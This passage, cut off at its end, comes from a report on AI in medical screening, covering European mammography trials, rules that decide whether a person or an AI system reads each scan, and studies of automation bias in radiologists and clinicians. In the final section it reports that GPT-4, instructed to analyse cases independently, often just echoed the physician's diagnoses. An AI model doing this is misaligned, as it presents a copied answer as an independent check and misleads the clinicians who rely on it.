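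Extra reviews for 1,345 women led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by double reading. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so someone had noticed a problem and the arbiters had dismissed it. An extra review can therefore correct a bad decision as well as an oversight. It took about 122 reviews to find each additional cancer, although 63% of the reviews lasted 30 seconds or less. Recalls rose by 11%.

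Mia's exclusion criteria ruled out 1,260 women, and an IT fault kept the scans of another 4,992 from reaching it. A programme that relied on Mia to save work would still need enough staff to double-read scans like these.

In PRAIM, the German study, the check comes sooner, and the radiologist who read the scan responds to it. The software, Vara, labels the least suspicious scans "normal" before anyone reads them. For the most suspicious scans, it shows nothing at first. If the radiologist reads one of these as clear, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can change the verdict or reject the alert.

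For each of 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used Vara. Radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 of these examinations and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 examinations with an alert. This yield is much better than GEMINI's because Vara had a much higher threshold. It rated 1.5% of scans as highly suspicious, while Mia would have recalled more than 14%.

Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without Vara. That seems too strong, because for more than half of the women only one of the two radiologists used Vara, and the other might have flagged some of these cancers. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right.

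The overall results look good but depend heavily on statistical adjustment:

| Per 1,000 women | With Vara | Without Vara |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The researchers had to adjust the figures because radiologists chose whether to use Vara for each scan. Some preferred it for scans labelled normal and read the more suspicious ones on their usual screens, which put more cancers in the comparison group. The adjustment is reasonable, and a placebo test found almost no effect where there should have been none, but more than half of the estimated gain comes from the adjustment. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found larger pooled gains in non-randomised studies than in randomised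 and paired trials, and warn that confounding would produce this pattern.

About 60% of the additional cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have harmed the woman, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

An alert or an extra review can catch a cancer that people overlook if the software flags it, but not one that the software also rates as harmless. Nor can it remove a false alarm that a radiologist has already raised. Cancers missed by both may be especially common in some groups. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that the software located only three of 18 interval cancers among women who had had breast surgery or had clips left in the breast after a biopsy.

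### One reader or two

MASAI used AI to decide how much human reading each scan should get. It is the only one of the five studies that assigned women to an arrangement at random, so its results are the hardest to attribute to other causes. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The control group had double reading without AI.

In the other group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that one radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists saw the software's marks on suspicious areas only for scans that scored 8 or higher.

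*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table also includes cancer counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and counts of reads from EMJ's *AI Boosts Cancer Detection in Swedish Mammography Trial*.

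| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Human reads | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The number of reads fell by 44%, as it had in the interim results. ecancer reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had set 20% as the largest increase they would accept, so the result shows that cutting the reads nearly in half didn't make interval cancers much more common. Because the confidence interval includes both decreases and increases, the result doesn't show that AI made interval cancers rarer.

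The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Randomly assigned groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers, but the AI group had 76 more cancers at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers in the next two years. Some of the other 65 could be due to chance, some were probably cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening, and some may never have caused harm. All three raise sensitivity. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the double-reading group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%.

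Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, so the whole gain is unlikely to have come from detecting harmless abnormalities. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI's arrangement catches errors by having a second radiologist read the scans most likely to show cancer and by marking areas that a reader might overlook. It is weakest when a cancer gets a low score, because only one radiologist reads that scan. The Medical Republic's *AI could halve mammogram reading workload* quotes the trial's researchers on earlier studies of the same software, in which 87–90% of cancers found at screening got the top score, but only 45% of interval cancers did. More than half of the interval cancers, which double reading had missed, would therefore get only one reader.

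The trial also changed both the number of readers and what they saw at once, so its main results can't show how much of the gain came from the marks. A programme that used the scores without the marks might find fewer cancers than MASAI did.

### AI in place of one radiologist

ScreenTrustCAD tested a simpler change. At Capio St Göran's Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women between April 2021 and June 2022. The radiologists did not see the AI system's results while reading. Because all three assessed the same women, the researchers could work out what would have happened with any of them missing. Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023) gives the cancers, and Nicholls, in *One AI, one radiologist*, gives most of the recalls:

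| Who flags scans | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | About 1,700 | 269 |

A team of two radiologists and an AI system would miss 19 more cancers without the AI system and eight more without one of the radiologists, or about one for every 7,000 women. Removing a radiologist would also halve the number of reads the hospital's radiologists have to do. The AI system added few unnecessary recalls. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI system had flagged their scans than if a radiologist had.

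Radiologists discussed the flagged scans before recalling anyone, so even the "AI only" row includes human judgment. The table also leaves out any cancer that both radiologists and the AI system missed. One radiologist and an AI system can each catch cancers the other misses, but together they would still miss any that only the second radiologist would have noticed.

The hospital replaced one of its two readers in June 2023. Nicholls reports that recalls have since fallen by 26% and false positives by 13%, while cancer detection has risen by 12.2%. These figures can't all describe the same comparison. If recalls fell by 26% while radiologists found more cancers, false positives must have fallen by more than 26%. The figures also come from before-and-after comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the trial.

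GEMINI simulated a more cautious version, in which Mia replaces the second reader only when Mia and the first reader both see no reason for a recall. This would have cut reads by 37% and lost none of the cancers that double reading had found. Combined with the extra reviews, it would have raised detection by 10.4% with about the same number of recalls. The combination would have cut reads by 31% if one person decided each extra review, but by only 19% if three people did. The simulation assumed that readers would behave the same way if they knew that no second person would look at most of the scans they cleared.

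Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, mostly retrospective simulations, covering about a million screens. When AI replaced one reader, detection stayed about the same, but the effect on recalls varied widely between studies. They warn that replacing a reader may just move the work to arbitration, since someone has to settle each disagreement between the radiologist and the software. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) describes an NHS evaluation that tested Google's software and followed cases into arbitration.

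### Scans that nobody reads

In Córdoba, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues went further and let AI clear scans without a human reader. Their trial included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The AI system, Transpara, classified about two thirds of the scans as low risk, which counted as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 48 to 55 per 1,000.

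Radiologists found more cancers while reading fewer scans. The gain must have come from the support they had on the remaining third, because the filter clears scans, and clearing a scan never finds a cancer. A programme could use that support without the filter, and might then find slightly more cancers while saving no reads.

For each additional cancer detected, about six more healthy women were recalled. The local rules may be partly responsible. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the same programme, explains that Córdoba recalls a woman if either reader flags her scan, with no arbitration. If the software makes just one reader suspicious, that can therefore lead directly to a recall. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography.

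In routine use, radiologists would never open a scan that the filter had cleared, so a cancer it missed would be found only when the woman had symptoms or returned for her next screening. The trial had some protection against this because it used a paired design that also assessed the women by standard double reading (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), so radiologists could find cancers that the filter had missed.

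PRAIM gives a rough idea of how many cancers this would involve, although it used different software, called Vara. Radiologists read the 262,055 scans that Vara classified as normal and found 45 cancers, or about one in 5,800 scans. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

The trade-off is clearer in the group that used Vara. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans Vara had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Automatic clearance would have spared the other 1,885 women a false alarm but left those 20 cancers undetected, at least for a while. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the delay would do, which PRAIM has not yet measured.

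The scans labelled normal may have contained more than 20 cancers. Radiologists in the comparison group, who could not see the labels, found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that Vara had classified as normal. At that rate, the radiologists who could see the labels would have found about 36 among their 154,891. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on one without a label or an alert, so they may have looked less carefully. But they recalled these women slightly more often than the comparison group did, which doesn't suggest that they simply accepted the label. The numbers of cancers are small, and women were not randomly assigned to the groups. If the label does make radiologists less attentive, a quick human look at low-risk scans protects patients less than it seems to.

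An AI filter can also get worse without anyone noticing. During GEMINI, the researchers stopped all changes to the mammography machines because earlier work had suggested that a hardware or software change could affect the AI system's performance. Radiologists would have a chance to notice such a problem in the scans under double reading, but nobody looks at most scans under automatic clearance. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes Elías-Cabot and colleagues' call for automatic image-quality checks and continuous software monitoring before a programme adopts their arrangement.

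### How much work the arrangements save

Counting reads exaggerates the time saved, because the scans that AI clears are usually the quick ones. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan labelled normal and 67 seconds on any other scan. With 56.7% of scans labelled normal, the average time per scan was:

(0.567 × 39) + (0.433 × 67) = 22 + 29 = 51 seconds

Clearing the normal scans automatically would save 22 of the 51 seconds. The number of reads would fall by 57%, but reading time by only about 43%. Radiologists would also spend their whole day on the harder scans, which might tire them more.

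Some of the most expensive work may not shrink. MASAI's researchers had expected AI to change the number of consensus meetings, in which radiologists reassess unclear cases together, but The Medical Republic reports that it didn't.

A programme with enough radiologists but too many missed cancers could add GEMINI's extra review or PRAIM's alert. For a programme short of radiologists, MASAI's arrangement has the best evidence, because it is the only one with both random assignment and a published comparison of interval cancers. The Córdoba arrangement would save another 427 reads per 1,000 women, but only because no person would look at the low-risk scans.

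### Where one radiologist reads alone

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. From the early 2000s, *computer-aided detection* software there marked possible cancers for the radiologist, an early version of the assistive model. Ciurescu and colleagues write that the programs produced many false marks, and that a large analysis of community practice found no improvement in accuracy and a decline on some measures.

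False marks matter so much in screening because few of the women screened have cancer. If five women in 1,000 have cancer and the software puts one false mark on every second scan, the radiologist has to dismiss 100 false marks for each cancer. A radiologist who dismisses nearly every mark may well dismiss a correct one too, but taking every mark seriously means recalling far too many women.

European programmes had hoped the same technology could replace a second reader. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a 2012 review, found only four studies that met its criteria and concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

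Today's systems learn from large collections of images and are much more accurate than older ones, which relied on features that engineers chose. But their marks on a scan can still affect how people read it. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. The readers' median sensitivity to cancers that the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and it deliberately included many AI errors, so the usual effect is probably smaller. The effect would matter more where no second person reads the scan.

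The European results on cancer detection may partly carry over to single reading. A lone radiologist misses more cancers than a pair, so an alert after the radiologist's own reading could reveal more missed cancers. But it could also raise a recall rate that is already high. One American study in Sossavi and colleagues' review had a recall rate of 11.8% before AI, four times the rate for two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD. When radiologists in the American study began to see AI marks, recalls barely changed and detection rose from 5.9 to 7.3 per 1,000, but the rise was not statistically significant.

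The same review includes a simulation of an AI filter at one American centre. Detection fell only slightly, from 6.52 to 6.48 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls fell from 7.2% to 6.4%. The researchers set the filter's threshold so that it filtered out none of the cancers radiologists had found in a separate set of scans. A filter in routine use would need the same kind of local testing.

MASAI's savings don't carry over to the United States, because they come from removing a second read that most American women never have. The trial assigned about 90% of scans to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. An American clinic that followed the same rule would need a second reader for the remaining tenth, adding about 100 reads per 1,000 women, while the Swedish programme saved more than 900.

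## Assigning each case to a person, an AI system or both

MASAI and the Córdoba trial used a risk score to decide how much human reading each scan got, so someone had to choose the cut-offs. *Deferral* is a rule by which an AI system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. One way to set this rule is to estimate the average loss from each option for cases with the same score, and choose the option with the smallest loss.

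### Finding the cheapest option

The costs to count are missed illness, false alarms and human time. If *p* is the AI system's estimate of the chance that someone is ill, the expected costs are:

automatic clearance = *p* × cost of a miss

automatic recall = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

human read = cost of the read + *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

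Suppose a miss costs 50, a false alarm 1 and a human read 0.1, and the human reader has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. For a scan with a 2% chance of illness, a human read costs:

0.1 + (0.02 × 0.15 × 50) + (0.98 × 0.05 × 1) = 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.049 = 0.30

| AI's probability of illness | Automatic clearance | Automatic recall | Human read | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.16 | Clearance |
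| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | Human read |
| 60% | 30 | 0.40 | 4.6 | Recall |

Having a person read a scan with a 60% probability of illness is expensive because most people with that score are ill, and the reader would wrongly clear 15% of those who are. With these costs, a person should read the scans with a probability of illness between about 0.35% and 10%. Even if human time were free, automatic clearance would be cheapest below about 0.12%, because a person reading many healthy scans also raises false alarms.

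These cut-offs depend on the costs chosen. If a miss cost 200 instead of 50, a human read would be cheaper than automatic clearance even at 0.1%.

Above all, the example assumes that the AI's probabilities are accurate, so that 2% of the people with a score of 2% are ill. It also assumes that the human reader is equally accurate at every score and stays that accurate once the easy scans stop arriving.

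A human reader may not be equally accurate at every AI score, because an illness that the AI system rates as unlikely may also be hard for a person to see. At a score of 0.5%, if the reader's accuracy is constant, the expected loss is 0.25 for clearing the case without a human read and 0.19 for having a person read it. If the reader finds only 40% of the ill people with that score, the expected loss with a human read rises to 0.30, and the read is no longer worthwhile.

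A hospital could also show the AI's probability to the person reading the scan. A reader who knew how to use the probability would decide at least as well as one reading alone, because they would ignore it whenever it didn't help, but radiologists don't always manage this.

### Testing radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on this choice, with an analysis revised in August 2026. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI system was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and given only the image.

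In the experiment, radiologists read some X-rays with nothing else, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible condition, the radiologists estimated its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. A further 35 read each X-ray first without AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how each radiologist's view of a patient changed after they saw the AI's prediction.

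Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital provided the reference standard, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts. Many chest conditions have no definitive test.

The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a measure where guessing would score 0.5. The best statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' would have scored 0.88, so using both could have improved accuracy.

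Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the experts' verdicts. That figure may slightly overstate the history's value, because the experts had seen it too. The radiologists also took the AI's predictions into account, moving their own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. But the predictions produced no significant improvement on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer when they had them.

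On average, gains and losses cancelled out. AI predictions helped when they put the probability of a condition close to zero, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, and harmed those who had confidently ruled a condition out and were right more often than not. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Why a good prediction can make a reader worse

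Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with two mistakes. The first is *automation neglect*, which means giving an AI system's output less weight than it deserves. They measured it with this model:

log of the odds after seeing the AI's prediction = *b* × log of the AI's evidence + *d* × log of the radiologist's own odds

The "AI's evidence" is the number by which its prediction should multiply the odds. If radiologists combined this evidence with their own correctly, the weight they gave the AI's evidence (*b*) and the weight they gave their own (*d*) would both equal 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. Open distrust doesn't seem to explain this, because only 16% of participants in the closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate.

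Automation neglect wastes information but doesn't explain the harm, because a radiologist who adjusts an assessment too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

The harm comes from treating overlapping evidence as independent. The radiologist and the AI system look at the same X-ray, so the AI's prediction partly reflects what the radiologist has already seen. Radiologists in the study behaved as if the whole prediction were new information, in effect counting some of the evidence twice.

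Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI system's estimate is 30%. For someone who hadn't seen the X-ray, that estimate would raise the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, nearly a fourfold increase. A radiologist who treats the estimate as new evidence but gives it a weight of only 0.26 multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and goes from 50% to 59%.

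But suppose that when a shadow this obvious really is disease, the AI system usually gives a probability well above 30%. Then its 30% is a reason to doubt that the shadow is disease, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate from 50% instead of raising it.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how a radiologist who made this second mistake would respond. They then measured how much AI predictions changed the distance between the radiologists' actual probabilities and the experts' verdicts. Across all readings, that distance averaged 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

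| Expected response to the AI's prediction | Share of readings | Change in distance from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | 0.095 closer |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | 0.032 further away |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 0.042 further away |

The large gains in a quarter of the readings roughly offset the smaller losses in the rest, so the average barely changed. A model that included only automation neglect predicted gains in all three groups.

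Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This is evidence against legal caution as another explanation, because legally cautious radiologists would be willing to raise a probability after seeing the AI's prediction but not to lower it.

### Why few X-rays should go to both

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out which option was cheapest at each AI probability. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and estimated from the radiologists' treatment decisions that a false alarm was half as bad as a miss.

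When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists did better with its predictions, but the AI alone did better still and took none of their time. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. Having a radiologist use the AI's prediction was therefore rarely the best choice in either situation.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. Even if a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in only 51% of cases, and should read most of those without AI. Compared with radiologists reading every case alone, the best division of cases would reduce the harm from errors and save $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

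The result depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining the evidence. If they made none and a miss cost $10,000, the AI alone should decide only 21% of cases, and radiologists with AI should decide the rest. Training might therefore change which arrangement is best, but the experiment didn't test this.

Individual radiologists also differed from the average, and 48% of them did better with AI. A newer system that could read the clinical history would have some of the information that made the radiologists useful. In the Córdoba trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers, so other kinds of support may work better than a list of probabilities.

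### Learning the rule from past cases

A hospital can use past cases to estimate how accurate a person is at each score, instead of assuming that the person is equally accurate at all of them. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019) describes an early attempt. An AI system diagnosed pneumonia by itself in the cases where it was confident, which made up more than half of the test cases, and a group of radiologists decided the rest together. The combination was more accurate than either the radiologists or the AI alone.

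The best-known system of this kind is CoDoC, which Google researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, explains how it works. The hospital keeps its existing diagnostic AI unchanged and collects past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's decision, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test.

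CoDoC uses these cases to estimate how often the clinician and the AI are right at each score. The hospital chooses how much weight to give sensitivity and specificity, and CoDoC passes a case to the clinician if clinicians do better than the AI at that score under the chosen weighting. For example, if clinicians do better on cases scored between 0.2 and 0.4, those cases go to them. The scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, because CoDoC learns from the data how reliable the AI is at each score.

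Past cases are often scarce, especially those with the disease, so one unusual case could shift a cut-off a long way. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates using cases with similar scores. Smoothing gave better results than a simple search for cut-offs when the dataset was small, but made little difference with large datasets.

In a simulation with British mammograms, CoDoC passed uncertain cases to the usual double reading. It found as many cancers as double reading of every case, while recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human reads fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. On an American dataset, specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% with fewer than half as many human reads, though the test cases included only about 30 cancers.

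Results for tuberculosis were mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, and CoDoC improved specificity for three of them by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. For the other two, CoDoC gained almost nothing even when the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases, so no rule that used only the AI's score could have helped much. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before buying a deferral system.

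All of these results come from old readings by people who did not know that a rule would later select some of their cases. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical". Later researchers have built on the idea. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025), for example, a similar system for judging liver scarring needed a radiologist for only 8% to 26% of scans.

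### Choosing between three readers

CoDoC uses only the AI's score. *Learning to defer* is a broader family of methods that train a model, often called a rejector, to choose who should decide each case. The rejector can also use the image or the type of condition. Researchers have usually tested these methods with simulated human readings, made by adding random errors to the correct answers.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used the real readings from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Its rejector could assign each case to the AI, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction.

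| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologist with AI | 92.3% |
| Rejector choosing between AI and radiologist alone | 92.0% |
| Rejector choosing between all three | 97.5% |

The standard two-option method did no better than the AI alone. The third option made a large difference, and the rejector still passed only 38% of cases to a person.

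This seems to conflict with the finding that cases should seldom go to a radiologist using AI. One reason may be that Sun and colleagues pooled the readings of several radiologists into one, since no single radiologist had read all the X-rays. Averaging can cancel out individual mistakes in using AI. Sun and colleagues also measured accuracy across 14 conditions, while Agarwal and colleagues looked mainly at two broad conditions and weighed misses, false alarms and time.

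The rejector may also have learned only which reader to use for each condition, rather than which X-rays are hard. A version given only the name of the condition was just as accurate, at 97.5%, though it had to make the same choice for every X-ray with that condition. Adding general image features made this type of rejector worse. If the result holds up, a hospital might get most of the benefit from a short list that assigns each condition to a reader. But the dataset has only 324 images, and overall accuracy can hide misses.

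### Confident errors and unfamiliar cases

A deferral rule protects patients only when the AI system's output shows some sign that it might be wrong. If the system gives a seriously ill patient a risk score of 0.1%, the rule clears that patient without human review. Such errors are hard to detect even when the scores are accurate on average.

Suppose 10,000 people have a score of 0.1% and ten of them are ill, as predicted. Five of the ten are among 500 women with earlier breast surgery, whose true risk is therefore 1%. With the costs in the first example, clearing one of these women costs 0.50 on average, while a human read costs 0.22. The hospital should have a person read their scans, but it would not discover this by checking the scores' accuracy across all 10,000 people.

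Dvijotham and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their mammography AI, which had lower specificity than human readers for women over 70. CoDoC passed more of these women's cases to readers without being given their age. This recovered much of the lost specificity but did not match the readers' performance.

Language models can be poor at judging when to decline a case. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave models psychiatric cases and let them decline to diagnose. Most of the models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that experts considered too incomplete. Mistral-3.1-24B did this less often but declined nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information. The named models in that comparison are small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the best models.

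*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) adds the option of asking for another fact about the patient when information is missing, instead of passing the case to a doctor. If one question would settle the matter, asking it could use fewer resources than a doctor's review, and a doctor who received the incomplete case might have to ask it anyway.

A new scanner or a different population can also change what a score means, and the AI system may not become less confident. When Dvijotham and colleagues used their mammography AI on an American population it had not learned from, its accuracy fell. CoDoC still improved on both the AI and the human readers, but only after learning from 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer. A hospital that copied the rule from elsewhere would not have this protection.

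### How people change when only some cases arrive

Deferral can also change how people make decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician considered nine written cases based on real patients and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together.

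Clinicians had no AI help on the first three cases. For the other six, some saw all of the AI's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the wrong predictions recovered part of this loss, so deferral reduced automation bias.

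But clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than clinicians with no AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, though all had confirmed that it didn't. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI at work. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites this result as evidence that deferral moves errors instead of removing them.

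The study tested deferral under more favorable conditions than those in a hospital. Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to find and hide every wrong prediction, which no real system can do.

The mix of cases sent to people also matters. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral rules on chest X-rays, about 3% of which belonged to the rarer class. When the rules sent about 10% of all X-rays to a human reader, they sent 38% to 48% of the rarer class. A rule should probably send rare illnesses to a reader more often, since an AI system has fewer examples of them to learn from, but the reader then sees a very different mix of patients from that in ordinary practice.

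To test whether this affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, but 62% when 90% were smooth. The same thing happened in reverse when most of the images were not smooth.

Participants seem to have become suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row and switched to the wrong answer. In screening, where most of the deferred scans would probably still be healthy, the equivalent mistake would be a false alarm. Radiologists have more training than these participants and know that disease is rare, so the effect on them could be much smaller. Earlier research on screening found the opposite problem, that people overlook what is rare.

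People may also choose to put in less effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) notes that deferral methods typically treat human accuracy and effort as fixed. In the paper's mathematical model, workers weigh the effort of checking an AI system against what they personally gain or lose from the result. A small difference in skill at spotting errors can then lead one worker to check carefully and another not to check at all. This can happen even with unbiased workers if they bear the effort of checking but not the full consequences of a mistake.

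These changes would alter the best cut-offs. If the reader's sensitivity in the first example fell from 85% to 75% and specificity from 95% to 90%, the range for human reading would shrink from 0.35–10% to about 0.5–6%. A hospital that kept the old cut-offs would still send human readers some cases that it could handle more cheaply another way.

The hospital can measure this only after the rule is in use, but by then people no longer read the scans the AI system clears. It could send readers a random 2% of those scans, mixed in with the deferred ones and not marked as cleared. At 0.1 per read, these reads would add 0.002 to the average cost of a cleared scan.

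## Deciding who goes first and what the reviewer sees

When a case goes to both a person and an AI system, someone has to decide who answers first and how much each sees of the other's work. There are four main options:

| Arrangement | How it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The person sees the AI's answer before forming a view | The person accepts a wrong answer |
| Person first | The person commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and can revise | The person ignores a correct answer |
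| Separate answers | Neither sees the other's answer until both have finished | More disagreements to settle |
| Alerts only | The AI system checks the person's work and interrupts if it detects a problem | The person takes silence as approval |

PRAIM's alert, which appeared only after a radiologist had cleared a suspicious scan, is an example of the last option.

The order matters because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one considers. People can anchor on an AI system's answer, but they can also anchor on their own first answer and dismiss good advice that comes later.

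### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using the same written cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. In December 2024 and January 2025, seventy US physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 given instructions for joint diagnosis.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave GPT-4 the case and saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed. They then gave GPT-4 the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its response. In both groups, GPT-4 could also produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with comments on each diagnosis.

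| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both AI groups did significantly better than physicians with conventional resources. The AI-first group did 3 percentage points better than the AI-second group (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

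The paper gives the score for AI alone as 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The first figure is the average of 30 answers, and the second appears to be their median, 89.5%, rounded up. The abstract puts this median next to the physicians' averages, which makes the AI's lead look larger than it was. On average, the AI-first physicians scored only two points lower than AI alone, and the paper found no significant difference between AI alone and physicians with AI.

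The order had a clearer effect on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would most directly affect a patient. On these, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16. The AI-second group also improved on its own first answers, with scores for these decisions rising in 52 of 146 cases and falling in 12 (8%), usually by one point out of four. Putting AI first may improve the average score, but it leaves no way to count how often AI made a physician's answer worse, because physicians in that group never gave an answer without it.

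Cases also took slightly less time when the AI went first, at 631 seconds each compared with 688. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, which widened it to about a minute and a half.

Goh and colleagues had found a gain of only two points with ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their larger gains to the way they structured the collaboration. This may be partly right, but their physicians were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The "conventional resources" score also comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at each case twice.

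### When the AI system copies the clinician

Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 29 cases where the AI went second, its supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time.

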